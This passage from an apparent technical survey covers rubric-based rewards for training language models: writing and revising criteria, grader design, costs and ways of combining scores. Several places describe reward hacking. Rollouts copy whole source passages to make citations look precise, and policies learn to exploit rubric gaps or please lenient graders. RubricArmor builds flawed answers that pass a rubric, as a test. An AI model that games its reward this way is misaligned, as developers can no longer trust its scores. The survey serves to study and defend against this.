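Showing the grader a reference answer raised scores almost as much as giving it a rubric written without one, and using the reference to write the rubric added about four more points. The physicians' rubrics did no better than the model's. The model that matched the physicians had expert-approved answers to work from, so this need not contradict Rezaei and colleagues' result. Expert knowledge seems to matter more than who turns it into criteria. It also mattered more than the choice of model. Without references, rubrics from six different models led to scores between 31.1 and 34.2, while giving o3-mini the references raised the score with its rubrics from 32.4 to 35.9.

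Other design choices had smaller or unexpected effects. Keeping only the essential items gave a score of 34.9, against 37.2 for the full rubric, so the less important items help. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8. Gunjal and colleagues consider the effect of weights minimal, and this result gives little reason to fine-tune them.

### Comparing better and worse responses

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) gives the rubric-writing model a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, because a reference answer alone doesn't show which of its qualities weaker responses lack. In one example, the task is to put "I was delighted to hear from you" into the negative. The preferred response is "I was not delighted to hear from you" and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". The model extracts a hard rule from the prompt, that the sentence must be negative.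 It then compares the responses and extracts a principle, that the rewrite must otherwise keep the original meaning. Both responses satisfy the hard rule, so the rubric needs the principle to distinguish them.

The same model then judges the pair using the rubric, and Liu and colleagues discard the rubric if the model picks the wrong response. They used the remaining rubrics to train one 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics and another to choose between responses. Together, the two models averaged 70.1 on tests of picking the better response, compared with 61.7 for the best rival of similar size and 57.7 for the same base model without the training. But the filter keeps rubrics that reproduce existing preferences, which for the science and medical data came from other reward models. If the preferences are biased towards long answers, the criteria could be too.

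RubricHub creates rubrics in three stages. First, several models write criteria in parallel, each given a sample response and a list of principles. Second, their lists are merged. Third, a model compares two of the best available responses and adds criteria that distinguish an exceptional answer from an excellent one, for example replacing "is the code correct?" with a criterion about edge cases and running time. Medical and writing prompts end up with more than 30 criteria on average. The table gives the scores of a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the rubrics from each stage.

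| Rubrics | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model, direct prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With sample response and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Every stage of RubricHub's procedure helps. The gain was larger when the procedure was used to rewrite the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, with the trained policy's HealthBench score rising from 47.7 to 62.1. Part of that rise is probably due to the newer models that wrote the new rubrics. One of them, GPT-5.1, had already reached 60.9 on RubricHub's own prompts without any special procedure.

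Zhang and colleagues argue that some prompts can't have a good rubric. For example, "explain machine learning" has too many valid answers to list. They rewrite such prompts before writing the criteria. Four strong models answer the original question, and another model extracts the key points and builds a realistic scenario whose answer depends on one or two of them. The rubric writer then compares a strong model's response with the policy's to find content the policy left out. A final filter keeps only prompts on which the policy passes between 20% and 50% of the time.

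One original question was roughly what testosterone level is safe in men. Without key points, a model narrowed it to a question about the figure in a particular medical guideline. All four sampled responses failed all six criteria, so the policy had nothing to learn from them. The version built on key points described a sports doctor reviewing a powerlifter's unusually high result, and 10 of its 13 criteria were each met by some responses but not others.

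On the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard, another test in which a model compares answers, the policy scored 71.0 before training and 76.5 after training with the full method. Training on rubrics for the original prompts lowered the score to 68.6. The method scored 71.1 without the comparison between strong and weak responses, and 69.7 without the final filter. However, the full method lowered the score for strictly following format instructions from 84.0 to 82.3.

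### Revising criteria during training

Zhang and colleagues base their criteria on the policy before training. After a few hundred steps, the policy has changed and makes different mistakes. Rezaei and colleagues therefore add criteria at every step. For each prompt, they sample eight responses from the current policy and eight from an earlier version. A language model compares the responses in pairs, lists differences that the rubric does not yet cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. About eight criteria remain after it removes duplicates, and these are added to the human-written rubric before the rewards are calculated.

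Their argument for doing this is partly mathematical. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of many criteria, of which the rubric contains only some. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

where *g*_U is the average update that the true reward would produce, *g*_R is the one that the rubric produces, and the last factor is the total absolute weight of the missing criteria. The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in the model. So the more weight the rubric leaves out, the further training can stray. The bound assumes that the criteria in the rubric are correct, and it offers no protection against adding a bad one.

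| Criteria used in training | Held-out everyday prompts (rubric score) | AlpacaEval wins (%) | AlpacaEval wins, corrected for length (%) | Arena-Hard wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, fixed | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus new criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus new criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The pairs changed the rubric score little but clearly changed the scores on the two outside tests. The 8.6-point gain on AlpacaEval shrinks to 2.4 points after correcting for length, so much of it comes from longer answers.

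*DR Tulu* revises the rubric to cover new information as well as new faults. Each prompt starts with permanent criteria that a model writes after a web search. At every training step, the model reads all the rollouts and the online material retrieved in them, then proposes further criteria. Positive criteria capture useful facts or strengths that the rubric doesn't mention yet. Negative criteria describe faults that nobody has to predict because they are already present in the rollouts, such as copying whole passages from sources to make the citations look precise.

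Shao and colleagues keep the list short by dropping any added criterion on which all rollouts score the same and ranking the rest by the standard deviation of their scores. For a yes-or-no criterion that a share *p* of the rollouts meets, this is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which peaks at 0.5 when half of them pass and falls to 0.33 when one in eight does. The ranking therefore favors criteria that divide the rollouts, whether or not those criteria matter. A criterion for a vital fact that only one rollout found can be cut while one for a trivial fact that half of them mention is kept.

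Adding evolving criteria to the permanent ones raised the average benchmark score by up to two points, and the gain grew as training went on. The method also worked without a stronger model to write the criteria and grade the responses. After 1,000 steps, the policy's score had risen from 53.9 to 59.6 with GPT-4.1 models in both roles, and to 58.3 with the small model from which the policy started.

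### Testing criteria before training

Developers can also look for faults in a rubric before the policy learns to exploit them. Two teams led by Haocheng Yang have tried this. One removes unnecessary criteria, and the other repairs criteria that have gaps.

Unneeded criteria do harm because they dilute the needed ones. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a question whose answer is Canberra, graded on one criterion for correctness and two for style. A wrong answer in the right style scores 2/3, while a correct answer in the wrong style scores 1/3. Such problems are hard to catch by reading the rubric. The team added a plausible but harmful criterion to HealthBench rubrics and had a language model pick the better version of each. The model was right 40% of the time when it compared the text of the two versions, and 91% of the time when it compared responses written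 to satisfy each one.

Their method tests each proposed criterion with two such comparisons. In the first, a model writes a response that meets the criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it doesn't. The criterion passes if a judge prefers the original. But the edit may have damaged a good response, so in the second comparison the model writes the best response it can while ignoring the criterion, then edits it to comply. The criterion is kept only if complying improves this response too. For example, "Check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps" fails when a single step settles the question equally well.

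RubricArmor starts with a complete rubric and looks for flaws in it. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, such as correctly naming Paris as the capital of France but placing it in Asia. If the grader gives the response full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model repairs the rubric, and the grader must then give the same response a lower score. For the patient's letter, the first model might write "If you feel dizzy, take another tablet", and the repaired rubric would name the right action. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds.

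Both teams measured how often the finished rubric gives the better of two responses the higher score. They used different models to write the rubrics, so the two rows aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Direct prompt | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics on Trial | 71.1% | 76.0% | 79.2% |
| RubricArmor | 70.1% | 74.0% | 77.1% |

RubricArmor's improvement did not come from longer rubrics, since the average length on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria. The improvement depended on writing out the flawed responses. Accuracy was lower, at 71.7%, when the attacker only described possible defects. Yang and colleagues also trained policies on the rubrics. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 18.2% with directly written rubrics and 24.3% with repaired ones. For a newer and stronger model, the rates were 41.7%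 and 42.4%, a difference too small to justify much extra work. The method relies throughout on a language model's judgment of what counts as a defect, so a fault the model fails to detect will stay in the rubric.

### Fixed or evolving

A fixed rubric gives developers a stable measure of progress. If the average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the responses meet more of the same criteria. Adding harder criteria partway through training could lower the average even as the responses improve. An expert, such as a doctor, can also review and approve a fixed rubric before training starts, which is impossible for criteria that a model writes during training.

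The changing scale is a smaller problem for training itself, since all the rollouts in a group face the same criteria. The greater danger is that what the policy is rewarded for can change in unintended ways. The model that adds criteria works from differences between the policy's own responses, and it may mistake an incidental difference for a sign of quality. Rezaei and colleagues collected one criterion that read "The response avoids any process that can't be reproduced without modern technology". That might suit a question about surviving in the wild, but it would be harmful in medicine.

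Evolving rubrics seem to catch things that fixed ones miss, but the measured benefit is modest, at about two points in both studies after AlpacaEval's correction for length. Both studies kept a fixed set of criteria, written by humans in one and based on a web search in the other, and added new criteria to it. Rezaei and colleagues tracked progress on separate prompts whose human-written rubrics never changed. The surgery could do the same by letting a model propose new criteria for the letters during training, and using a doctor's original list, on prompts outside the training set, to check whether the letters are getting better.

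## How a model grades a response against a rubric

During training, a grader applies the rubric to every rollout through grading calls, which are requests containing instructions, the text to judge and a required answer format. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) prints the instructions its graders received and reports how changing them affected the trained policies.

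### One call, from prompt to number

In their standard version, the grader sees the user's request, the policy's response and a single criterion. It must return a JSON object, a short text with named fields that a program can read. For the dosage criterion in the patient's letter, the object might look like this:

```json
{
  "explanation": "The letter gives the dose but no time of day.",
  "criteria_met": false
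}
```

The verdict is false because the criterion has two parts, and under the instructions a response must meet every part to pass. Lists of examples are an exception. If a criterion asks for the side effects of iron tablets "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation", a response that mentions only cramps still passes.

Criteria with negative weights need their own rule, because for them "met" means the fault is present. The letter tells the patient to leave the tablets off, so the correct verdict on the stopping criterion is true, which subtracts five points. A grader that used "true" to mean "good" would answer false and raise the letter's reward from 0.2 to 0.7.

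Some verdicts depend on how much the grader may infer. The letter says that the tablet relaxes the blood vessels and leaves the patient to infer that this lowers blood pressure. Zhang, Li and colleagues also tried strict instructions, which tell the grader to accept only what the response directly shows, and lenient ones, which let it accept what the response reasonably supports. The letter could fail the purpose criterion under the strict instructions and pass it under the lenient ones. A program then adds up the points, giving a reward of 0.2 if the letter passes that criterion and 0 if it fails.

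A grader may also be unable to decide, for example because the response refers to a missing attachment. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a free software package for rubric grading, allows a third verdict, "cannot assess", and lets the developer choose how to score it. If the grader gave this verdict on the letter's dosage, counting the criterion as failed would leave the reward at 0.2, and half credit would raise it to 0.35. The default is to skip the criterion, which removes its three points from the denominator and gives 2/7, or 0.29.

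Sometimes the program can't read the grader's output. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that draw on several mental skills, prevents most such failures with a schema that forces the output into the required fields, and repeats a failed call up to three times. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) collected 5,003 verdicts from each of three commercial models. Two of the models never failed. The third failed on nine calls, and the software recorded three of them as "unmet". With a default verdict of "unmet", a response loses points on an ordinary criterion but avoids the penalty on a negative one. For the stopping criterion, this would again raise the score from 0.2 to 0.7.

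### Explaining before or after the verdict

Many developers ask the grader for its explanation before its verdict, hoping that the verdict will draw on the reasoning. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared this order with the reverse and with no explanation. They trained two small policies with GRPO, each with a 3-billion-parameter grader and separately with a 20-billion-parameter one, and had a 120-billion-parameter model score the trained policies on four medical and scientific test sets. Giving the verdict before the explanation scored best in 12 of the 16 combinations of policy, grader and test set.

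With the smaller grader, one policy scored 0.371 on a set of research questions when the grader wrote its explanation before the grade, and 0.414 when it wrote the explanation after. With the larger grader, the order made little difference. One suggested reason is that a weak grader may write a mistaken explanation and then follow it.

The result is less clear than the count of 12 suggests. A model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the verdict can't change it. The same policy scored 0.398 with no explanation, and the gap between that and 0.414 must come from the wording of the request or from chance. In a repeat with a larger policy, putting the verdict first helped slightly on three test sets and lowered the score on the fourth from 0.533 to 0.498. Explanations still help a developer find out why a reward looks wrong, although *Autorubric* warns that a model can make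 up a justification that had no part in its decision.

### One call or many

The grader can judge each criterion in its own call or the whole rubric in one. Separate calls should keep a good impression on one criterion from affecting the next. In the experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues, separate calls produced better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons and more accurate verdicts in seven of eight settings. For one of the policies, the table shows how often all eight rollouts in a group received the same reward. When that happens, the policy can't learn anything from the group.

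| Grader | Subject | Separate calls | One call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Medicine | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | Science | 2.6% | 33.8% |
| 20 billion parameters | Medicine | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| 20 billion parameters | Science | 4.3% | 7.6% |

The small grader marked more criteria as met when given the whole rubric, especially those in the first and middle parts of the list. The larger grader's marks changed much less.

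Stronger commercial models seem to do no worse when they grade the whole rubric at once than when they grade one criterion at a time. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three models both ways on nine sets of human-judged texts, for 27 comparisons. Four differences were significant, two in each direction. After correction for multiple comparisons, only two remained, both gains of about six points for whole-rubric grading on essays by language learners. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results from whole-rubric grading, though with a single overall score.

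Grading criteria in separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests, but cost only 1.8 times as much with two of the three models and 1.2 times as much with the third. Most of the cost comes from the text the grader writes, and it has to write a verdict and an explanation for every criterion either way. Some providers also charge less for instructions they have just processed.

### Yes or no, or marks out of ten

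Human evaluators have long used rating scales, such as 1 to 5. According to Chen and colleagues, rubric designers have moved towards yes-or-no criteria because two people can mean different things by a 3. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a compromise with a middle mark for partial credit in *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark of 2,593 expert-written criteria for research reports. The model grader's agreement with people was about 20 points higher with two marks than with three, partly because three marks leave more room to disagree.

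For longer scales, two studies favour about five steps. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that human and model grades agreed most closely on the 0 to 5 scale. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on the use of stored memories, tested scales of 5 to 10 points with three graders and chose 5 points, but the test used only 30 samples.

Besides agreement, training depends on how well the marks separate responses. Yes-or-no marks produce many ties, like the two patient letters that both scored 0.8, and GRPO can't prefer one tied response to another. When Zhang, Li and colleagues replaced yes-or-no verdicts with marks from 0 to 10 on each criterion, ties became rarer in all eight settings. Policies trained on the 0-to-10 marks did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the larger grader. Yet the larger grader agreed less well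 with a reference panel of three stronger models when it gave these marks than when it gave yes-or-no verdicts. A less accurate reward can apparently train a better policy if it separates responses that a coarser one scores equally. Most of the gains were small, though, and the largest with the larger grader was from 0.557 to 0.589.

A long scale also helps little if the grader rarely uses the middle ratings. In one test in *Autorubric*, the reference labels were "somewhat satisfied" for 28 of 100 chatbot replies and "very satisfied" for 19. The grader, Gemini 3 Flash, gave those ratings to 8 and 61 replies, respectively.

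### What the grader sees

A developer can show the grader a reference answer along with the response. Gunjal and colleagues found that this helped a lot when the grader gave one overall mark without a rubric. It probably helps less when the criteria already contain the necessary facts, since a grader can check for "5 mg" and "morning" without a model letter. A grader might also credit the response with facts that appear only in the reference. Yu and colleagues hid their targets because of this risk. *Autorubric* supports reference answers but leaves them out by default.

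Many policies write private reasoning before the response that the user sees, and the developer has to decide whether to grade the reasoning too. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani et al., 2026) trains a policy to put its reasoning and its recommendations between different tags, so a program can separate them. Suppose the policy reasons that the patient should take the tablet every morning, but leaves this out of its letter to the patient. A grader that reads both parts could mark the dosage as met, although the patient never learns the time of day. Grading the reasoning would also push the policy to fill it with whatever satisfies the criteria. Both points favour grading only the final response, but they come from how the reward works rather than from an experiment.

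### General and purpose-built graders

Most graders are general language models with suitable instructions, but a developer can also train a model for the job, as Yu and colleagues did. *Autorubric* shows the benefit and the risk of training a grader. It uses 1,240 students' answers to four chemistry questions, which teaching assistants had marked on 27 yes-or-no criteria. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the assistants on 78.0% of the verdicts, and on 80.7% after seeing five marked examples per criterion. In an earlier study of the same answers, a much smaller model trained on the assistants' marking reached 86.8%. But when the researchers trained it on three of the questions and tested it on the fourth, its accuracy was between 61% and 69%. A grader that does well only on familiar criteria is of little use in rubric training, because almost every prompt has new ones.

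Newer purpose-built graders are meant to work with any rubric. They write no text and return only a probability for each permitted answer. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against their three general models. Each grader was significantly less accurate than a general model in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. Jev gave all 5,003 verdicts in 29 seconds for about 6 cents, while the general models, called separately for each criterion, took from 14 minutes to an hour and three quarters and cost between $1.84 and $20.59. *RubriX* (2026) describes another grader that generates no text. These graders are fast but don't explain their verdicts, so a developer who doubts one has only a probability to go on.

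### Autorubric

Developers have usually had to build rubric graders themselves, combining techniques from scattered papers. *Autorubric* provides these techniques in one package. A rubric can mix yes-or-no criteria, ordered scales and unordered categories, with positive or negative weights. By default, the grader judges each criterion in a separate call and must quote evidence from the response. It also receives the options on a scale in random order, because some models tend to choose options in certain positions. The developer can add marked examples, set how long the grader reasons or let several graders vote.

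Rao and Callison-Burch checked whether these precautions help, using 80 chatbot conversations with six criteria each. The table gives the percentage of 480 verdicts that matched the reference labels exactly.

| Setting | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order and three marked examples | 60.4 | 51.0 | 19.4 |
| Fixed order | 60.0 | 46.7 | 24.0 |
| No marked examples | 59.8 | 48.3 | 21.5 |
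| No precautions | 57.3 | 48.3 | 19.2 |

The choice of model matters far more than any setting. Fixing the order lowered one model's score by four points and raised another's by about as much. Letting the three models vote gave 57.1%, which is worse than Gemini alone, and it costs more. Each setting ran only once, and a language model wrote both the conversations and the labels, so differences of a point or two mean little. The results don't support using the same precautions for every grader.

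The package can also supply rewards for training. To demonstrate this, Rao and Callison-Burch took 402 prompts with detailed instructions and an average of 7.44 expert-written criteria each, and set aside 81 for validation. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 50 steps, using 32 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. Gemini 3 Flash graded the rollouts, at a cost of about $12.

The average score on the training prompts, which the policy was trained to increase, rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.793 in the fourth and 0.698 in the fifth. On the validation prompts, the score rose from 0.756 to a peak of 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45. Most of the improvement up to the peak was in style, phrasing and format, and some criteria about content and facts stayed unmet.

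The peak probably overstates the gain, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best step and to measure it. They also generated new responses from the original policy and the step-25 version and had GPT-5.4 mini grade them. The average score was 0.772 for the original and 0.795 for step 25, with higher scores on 25 prompts and lower scores on 18. Rao and Callison-Burch call this check inconclusive. The difference is small enough to be chance, and because both the responses and the grader had changed, the check can't establish whether the policy had adapted to its original grader.

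### What grading costs

If the grader judges each criterion in a separate call, the cost of grading is

$$\text{cost} = P \times G \times K \times c$$

where *P* is the number of prompts the policy answers during training, counting repeats, *G* the number of rollouts per prompt, *K* the number of criteria and *c* the price of a call. The *Autorubric* run used 32 prompts in each of 50 steps, so *P* is 1,600. With eight rollouts and 7.44 criteria, that makes about 95,000 calls. At $12 in total, each would have cost about 0.013 cents.

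A cost of $12 is surprisingly low for grading the training run. In the chemistry test, the same grader cost about 0.06 cents per verdict on answers of roughly 120 words, and the policy's responses were several times longer. Rao and Callison-Burch don't give the number of calls in the training run, and the run may have saved money by reusing stored results or judging several criteria at once. A developer planning a similar run should probably budget for more than $12.

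These amounts grow with the size of the run. One pass over Gunjal and colleagues' roughly 20,000 medical questions, with 7.5 criteria and 16 rollouts per question, requires 2.4 million verdicts. The table shows the cost of these verdicts at three rates derived from the costs reported in *Autorubric*. The rates for research reports are higher because the grader reads a long text for every criterion.

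| Grader and type of text | Price per verdict | Price of 2.4 million verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, short chemistry answers | 0.06 cents | $1,500 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, long research reports | 0.66 cents | $16,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, long research reports | 4.0 cents | $96,000 |

A benchmark needs this grading once for each model it tests, whereas training needs it for every rollout at every step. Speed also matters because the policy can't learn from a group of rollouts until the grader has scored them all. Teams therefore tend to train with a small, fast grader and use a stronger one for the final test. Zhang, Li and colleagues used graders with 3 and 20 billion parameters during training and one with 120 billion afterwards. Putting the whole rubric into one call also saves money, but their results suggest that this worsens grading most for the small graders that a team on a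 tight budget would choose.

The cheaper grader may also be more lenient. On the research reports, Gemini and Claude disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts, and in 452 of those Gemini marked the criterion as met and Claude did not. Nobody checked which was right. If leniency raises the score of every rollout in a group by the same amount, GRPO cancels the effect, but if it raises only the scores of responses with a certain feature, such as a confident tone, the policy learns to produce that feature.

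## Ways of combining rule scores and rubric scores

The programs and the grader give each rollout at least two scores, but GRPO needs a single basis for comparing rollouts. The method of combining the scores matters most when they disagree, for instance when the best-written response breaks a rule.

### One group of four letters

Suppose the policy has written four more letters about the blood-pressure tablet. This time a program compares the dose in each letter with the prescription and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A rubric, scored from 0 to 1, covers everything else. Letters A and B give the right dose. C is the best written of the four but gives the dose as 50 mg instead of 5 mg. D also has the wrong dose and is badly written.

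A weighted sum might weight the rubric score at 0.9 and the rule score at 0.1. A gate keeps the rubric score if the letter has the right dose and replaces it with zero otherwise. Stratified ranges give letters with the right dose a score between 0.9 and 1.1 and other letters a score between −0.1 and 0.1, with the exact value depending on the rubric score.

| Letter | Rule | Rubric | Weighted sum | Gate | Stratified ranges |
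|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.1 |
| D | 0 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.1 |

Another option is to normalize each score separately within the group and use the sum as the advantage. Letter A gets 0.87 for its dose and −0.68 for its rubric score, or 0.19 in total. The table below shows the advantages under all four schemes. Standard deviations use the sum of squared deviations divided by three.

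| Letter | Weighted sum | Gate | Stratified ranges | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.48 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.85 | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.81 | −0.78 | −0.68 | 0.15 |
| D | −1.18 | −0.78 | −1.02 | −1.89 |

With the weighted sum, training makes letters like C more likely and letters like A less likely, even though C could harm the patient. The gate and the stratified ranges reverse this. Separate normalization gives A a positive advantage, but C's is almost as large.

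Normalization stops one score from dominating because its numbers vary more. It doesn't give either score priority, so good writing can still make up for a wrong dose.

### Weighted sums

With a weight *w* on the rule, the reward is

$$R = w\, s_{\text{rule}} + (1 - w)\, s_{\text{rubric}}$$

A weighted mix of the two scores is simple to build, and it gives every response a graded reward, even one that fails the rule. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses such a mix to train a model that simulates computer environments, for example by predicting what a terminal will display after a command. A judge marks each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the average is multiplied by five to give a score between 5 and 25. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and awards 0 or 25. The rubric and rule scores are then weighted 9:1. The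 rubric provides detailed feedback, while the rule makes part of the reward depend on a check that the policy can't pass just by pleasing the judge.

A weight of one tenth on the rule score is enough for an anchor but too small to give the rule priority. In the example, A overtakes C only when *w* exceeds 1/3, and C falls below the group's average only when *w* exceeds 3/8. If both scores stay between 0 and 1, a weighted sum with *w* above 1/2 gives the rule full priority. Any letter with the right dose then beats any letter with the wrong one, because the first scores at least *w* and the second at most 1 − *w*.

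A score's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies within the group. The standard deviation across the four letters is 0.58 for the rule scores and 0.29 for the rubric scores, so a 9:1 weighting of rubric to rule gives an effective ratio of about 4.6:1. If all four letters had the right dose, the rule would add the same amount to each, and the rubric alone would determine the advantages, whatever its weight.

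Developers can also mix rewards across prompts, using rule checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which this worked better than either kind of reward alone. Each response gets only one kind of score, so the two can't conflict, but the method doesn't help when a prompt asks for a letter that needs both kinds of scoring.

### Gates

A gate multiplies the rubric score by the result of the rule check:

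$$R = g\, s_{\text{rubric}}, \qquad g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response passes} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

A gate sets the reward to zero when a response fails a check, which makes sense for faults that make the rest of the response worthless. But if all four letters in a group have the wrong dose, all four rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A gate also removes all credit from any response the checker wrongly rejects, and some checkers reject a large share of correct answers. Gates therefore suit essential requirements that can be checked accurately, such as the correct dose. They don't suit the 200-word limit, because an excellent letter of 201 words would get the same reward as a blank page.

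A gate may fail to hold if another part of the reward still pays for rejected responses. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, describe a case from an early version of their system. The policy wrote small software tools, each consisting of Python code and a description telling a model how to call it. The reward was

$$R = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{eval}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{judge}}$$

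where the first term checked that the description matched the code, the second was the share of test questions that a model answered correctly with the tool, and the third was a judge's opinion of the code. If the description named a function that the code didn't contain, the program gave zero, but the judge's rules only halved its score. At the fifth training step, none of the tools had this fault. At the sixth, 13.5% did, and the average reward fell sharply.

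Tam and colleagues illustrate the danger with a broken tool that the program rejects but the judge scores 0.4, so it still earns 0.2 in total. They advise developers to set the judge's score to zero whenever the program gives zero, or to use the judge only to rank responses that pass.

The advice is sound, but this collapse is weak evidence for it. A reward of 0.2 makes a response more likely only if the group's average is below 0.2, and the average for these tasks never fell below 1.3 in the logged steps. The system also stopped failed attempts before the judge saw them, so the judge could not have rewarded them directly. Tam and colleagues' other explanation seems more likely. The judge had favored code split into many helper functions, and as the policy adopted this style, its descriptions stopped matching the code.

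A judge can still help when its score is treated as a separate reward, as in the final system. Removing that reward lowered accuracy on unseen kinds of reasoning tasks from 78.3% to 67.8%.

Partial credit for failures does no harm if a failed response can never overtake one that passes. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) uses a tiered gate for web applications. An output without a valid page or valid source code gets 0, and one with valid code that would not run gets 0.1. An application that runs gets

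$$R = 0.2 + 0.8\,(1 - P)$$

where *P* is the sum of the penalties for faults found with the rubric, capped just below 1. The worst working application still beats the best broken one. A group made up entirely of failures can also teach the policy something, provided that some of them reach the 0.1 tier.

### Stratified ranges

Tao and colleagues, whose comparison of mathematics checkers showed how many correct answers a strict program rejects, designed stratified ranges to keep the program's verdict in charge without losing the finer distinctions. With the same width for both ranges, their formula simplifies to

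$$R = s_{\text{rule}} + a\,(2u - 1), \qquad u = \frac{q - q_{\min}}{q_{\max} - q_{\min}}$$

where *q* is the graded score, *q*_min and *q*_max are the lowest and highest graded scores among responses with the same rule result, and *a* is half the width of a range. In the example, *a* is 0.1. B has the higher rubric score of the two letters with the right dose, so *u* is 1 and its reward is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. A has the lower score, so *u* is 0 and its reward is 0.9. The ranges can't overlap as long as *a* is less than 0.5.

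Unlike a gate, this scheme still gives the policy something to learn when every response fails. It may also offset some of the checker's mistakes, since a correct answer it rejects will probably rank near the top of the lower range.

Tao and colleagues tested the scheme on mathematics, using a trained reward model instead of a rubric for the graded score. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems whose answers a program could easily check, on problems without such answers, and on a mixture of both. Each cell below gives the average score on four tests with easily checked answers, followed by the average on two tests without them. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 and 47.1.

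| Training problems | Reward model only | Rule check only | Stratified ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

The combination did best in every comparison. With a second, initially weaker model, it also beat the better of the two single rewards by 2.0 to 5.6 points. The gains in the table are smallest on the hard-to-check problems, although a program is least able to score those problems alone.

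Weighted sums of the same two signals did much worse than the stratified version. After training on the easily checked problems, the best of three sums scored 58.7 on the first group of tests, hardly more than the rule check's 58.3. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-check tests, the sums scored between 60.2 and 61.4, while the stratified version scored 73.2.

That comparison favors the ranges for two reasons. First, the full method also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely, and without this feature it scored 60.8 and 69.4. Second, the description of the weighted sums doesn't mention rescaling the reward model's scores, whose average rose above 30 in one of the team's other runs. Without rescaling, scores that large would far outweigh a rule check worth at most 1. A rubric score between 0 and 1 would be less likely to do so.

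Some of the benefit could also come from a better checker. Tao and colleagues replaced the program with a general language model that compared each answer with the key. Training on mixed problems with this checker gave 58.0 and 63.3, against 58.8 and 64.1 for the stratified ranges. The stratified ranges had a larger lead on the easily checked problems, with 62.0 and 66.3 against 58.1 and 62.5.

The scheme exaggerates small differences because it always stretches the rubric scores to fill the range. If A and B had rubric scores of 0.79 and 0.80, they would still receive 0.9 and 1.1. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so when every response in a group fails, the width of the range cancels out and the rubric score alone determines the advantages, at full size. Narrow ranges therefore limit the rubric's influence only in groups that contain both passes and failures.

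### Normalizing each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem. When developers add several rewards and normalize the total, GRPO can assign the same advantages to groups with quite different rewards. In the paper's example, the policy writes two responses, and each response receives two rewards of 0 or 1. If the rewards total 0 for the first response and 1 for the second, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the second response's total is 2.

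Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{ik} - \text{mean}_k}{\text{std}_k}$$

Here *r*_ik is reward *k* for response *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are those of reward *k* within the group. When the second response earns both rewards, the advantages become −1.41 and 1.41, twice as large as when it earns one. Normalizing again over the whole training batch keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards.

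The measured gains from GDPO over GRPO are modest. Liu and colleagues trained two small models to call software tools, with one reward for the correct call and another for the format. Averaged over five runs per method, accuracy rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with GDPO for the smaller model, and from 39.2% to 40.9% for the larger.

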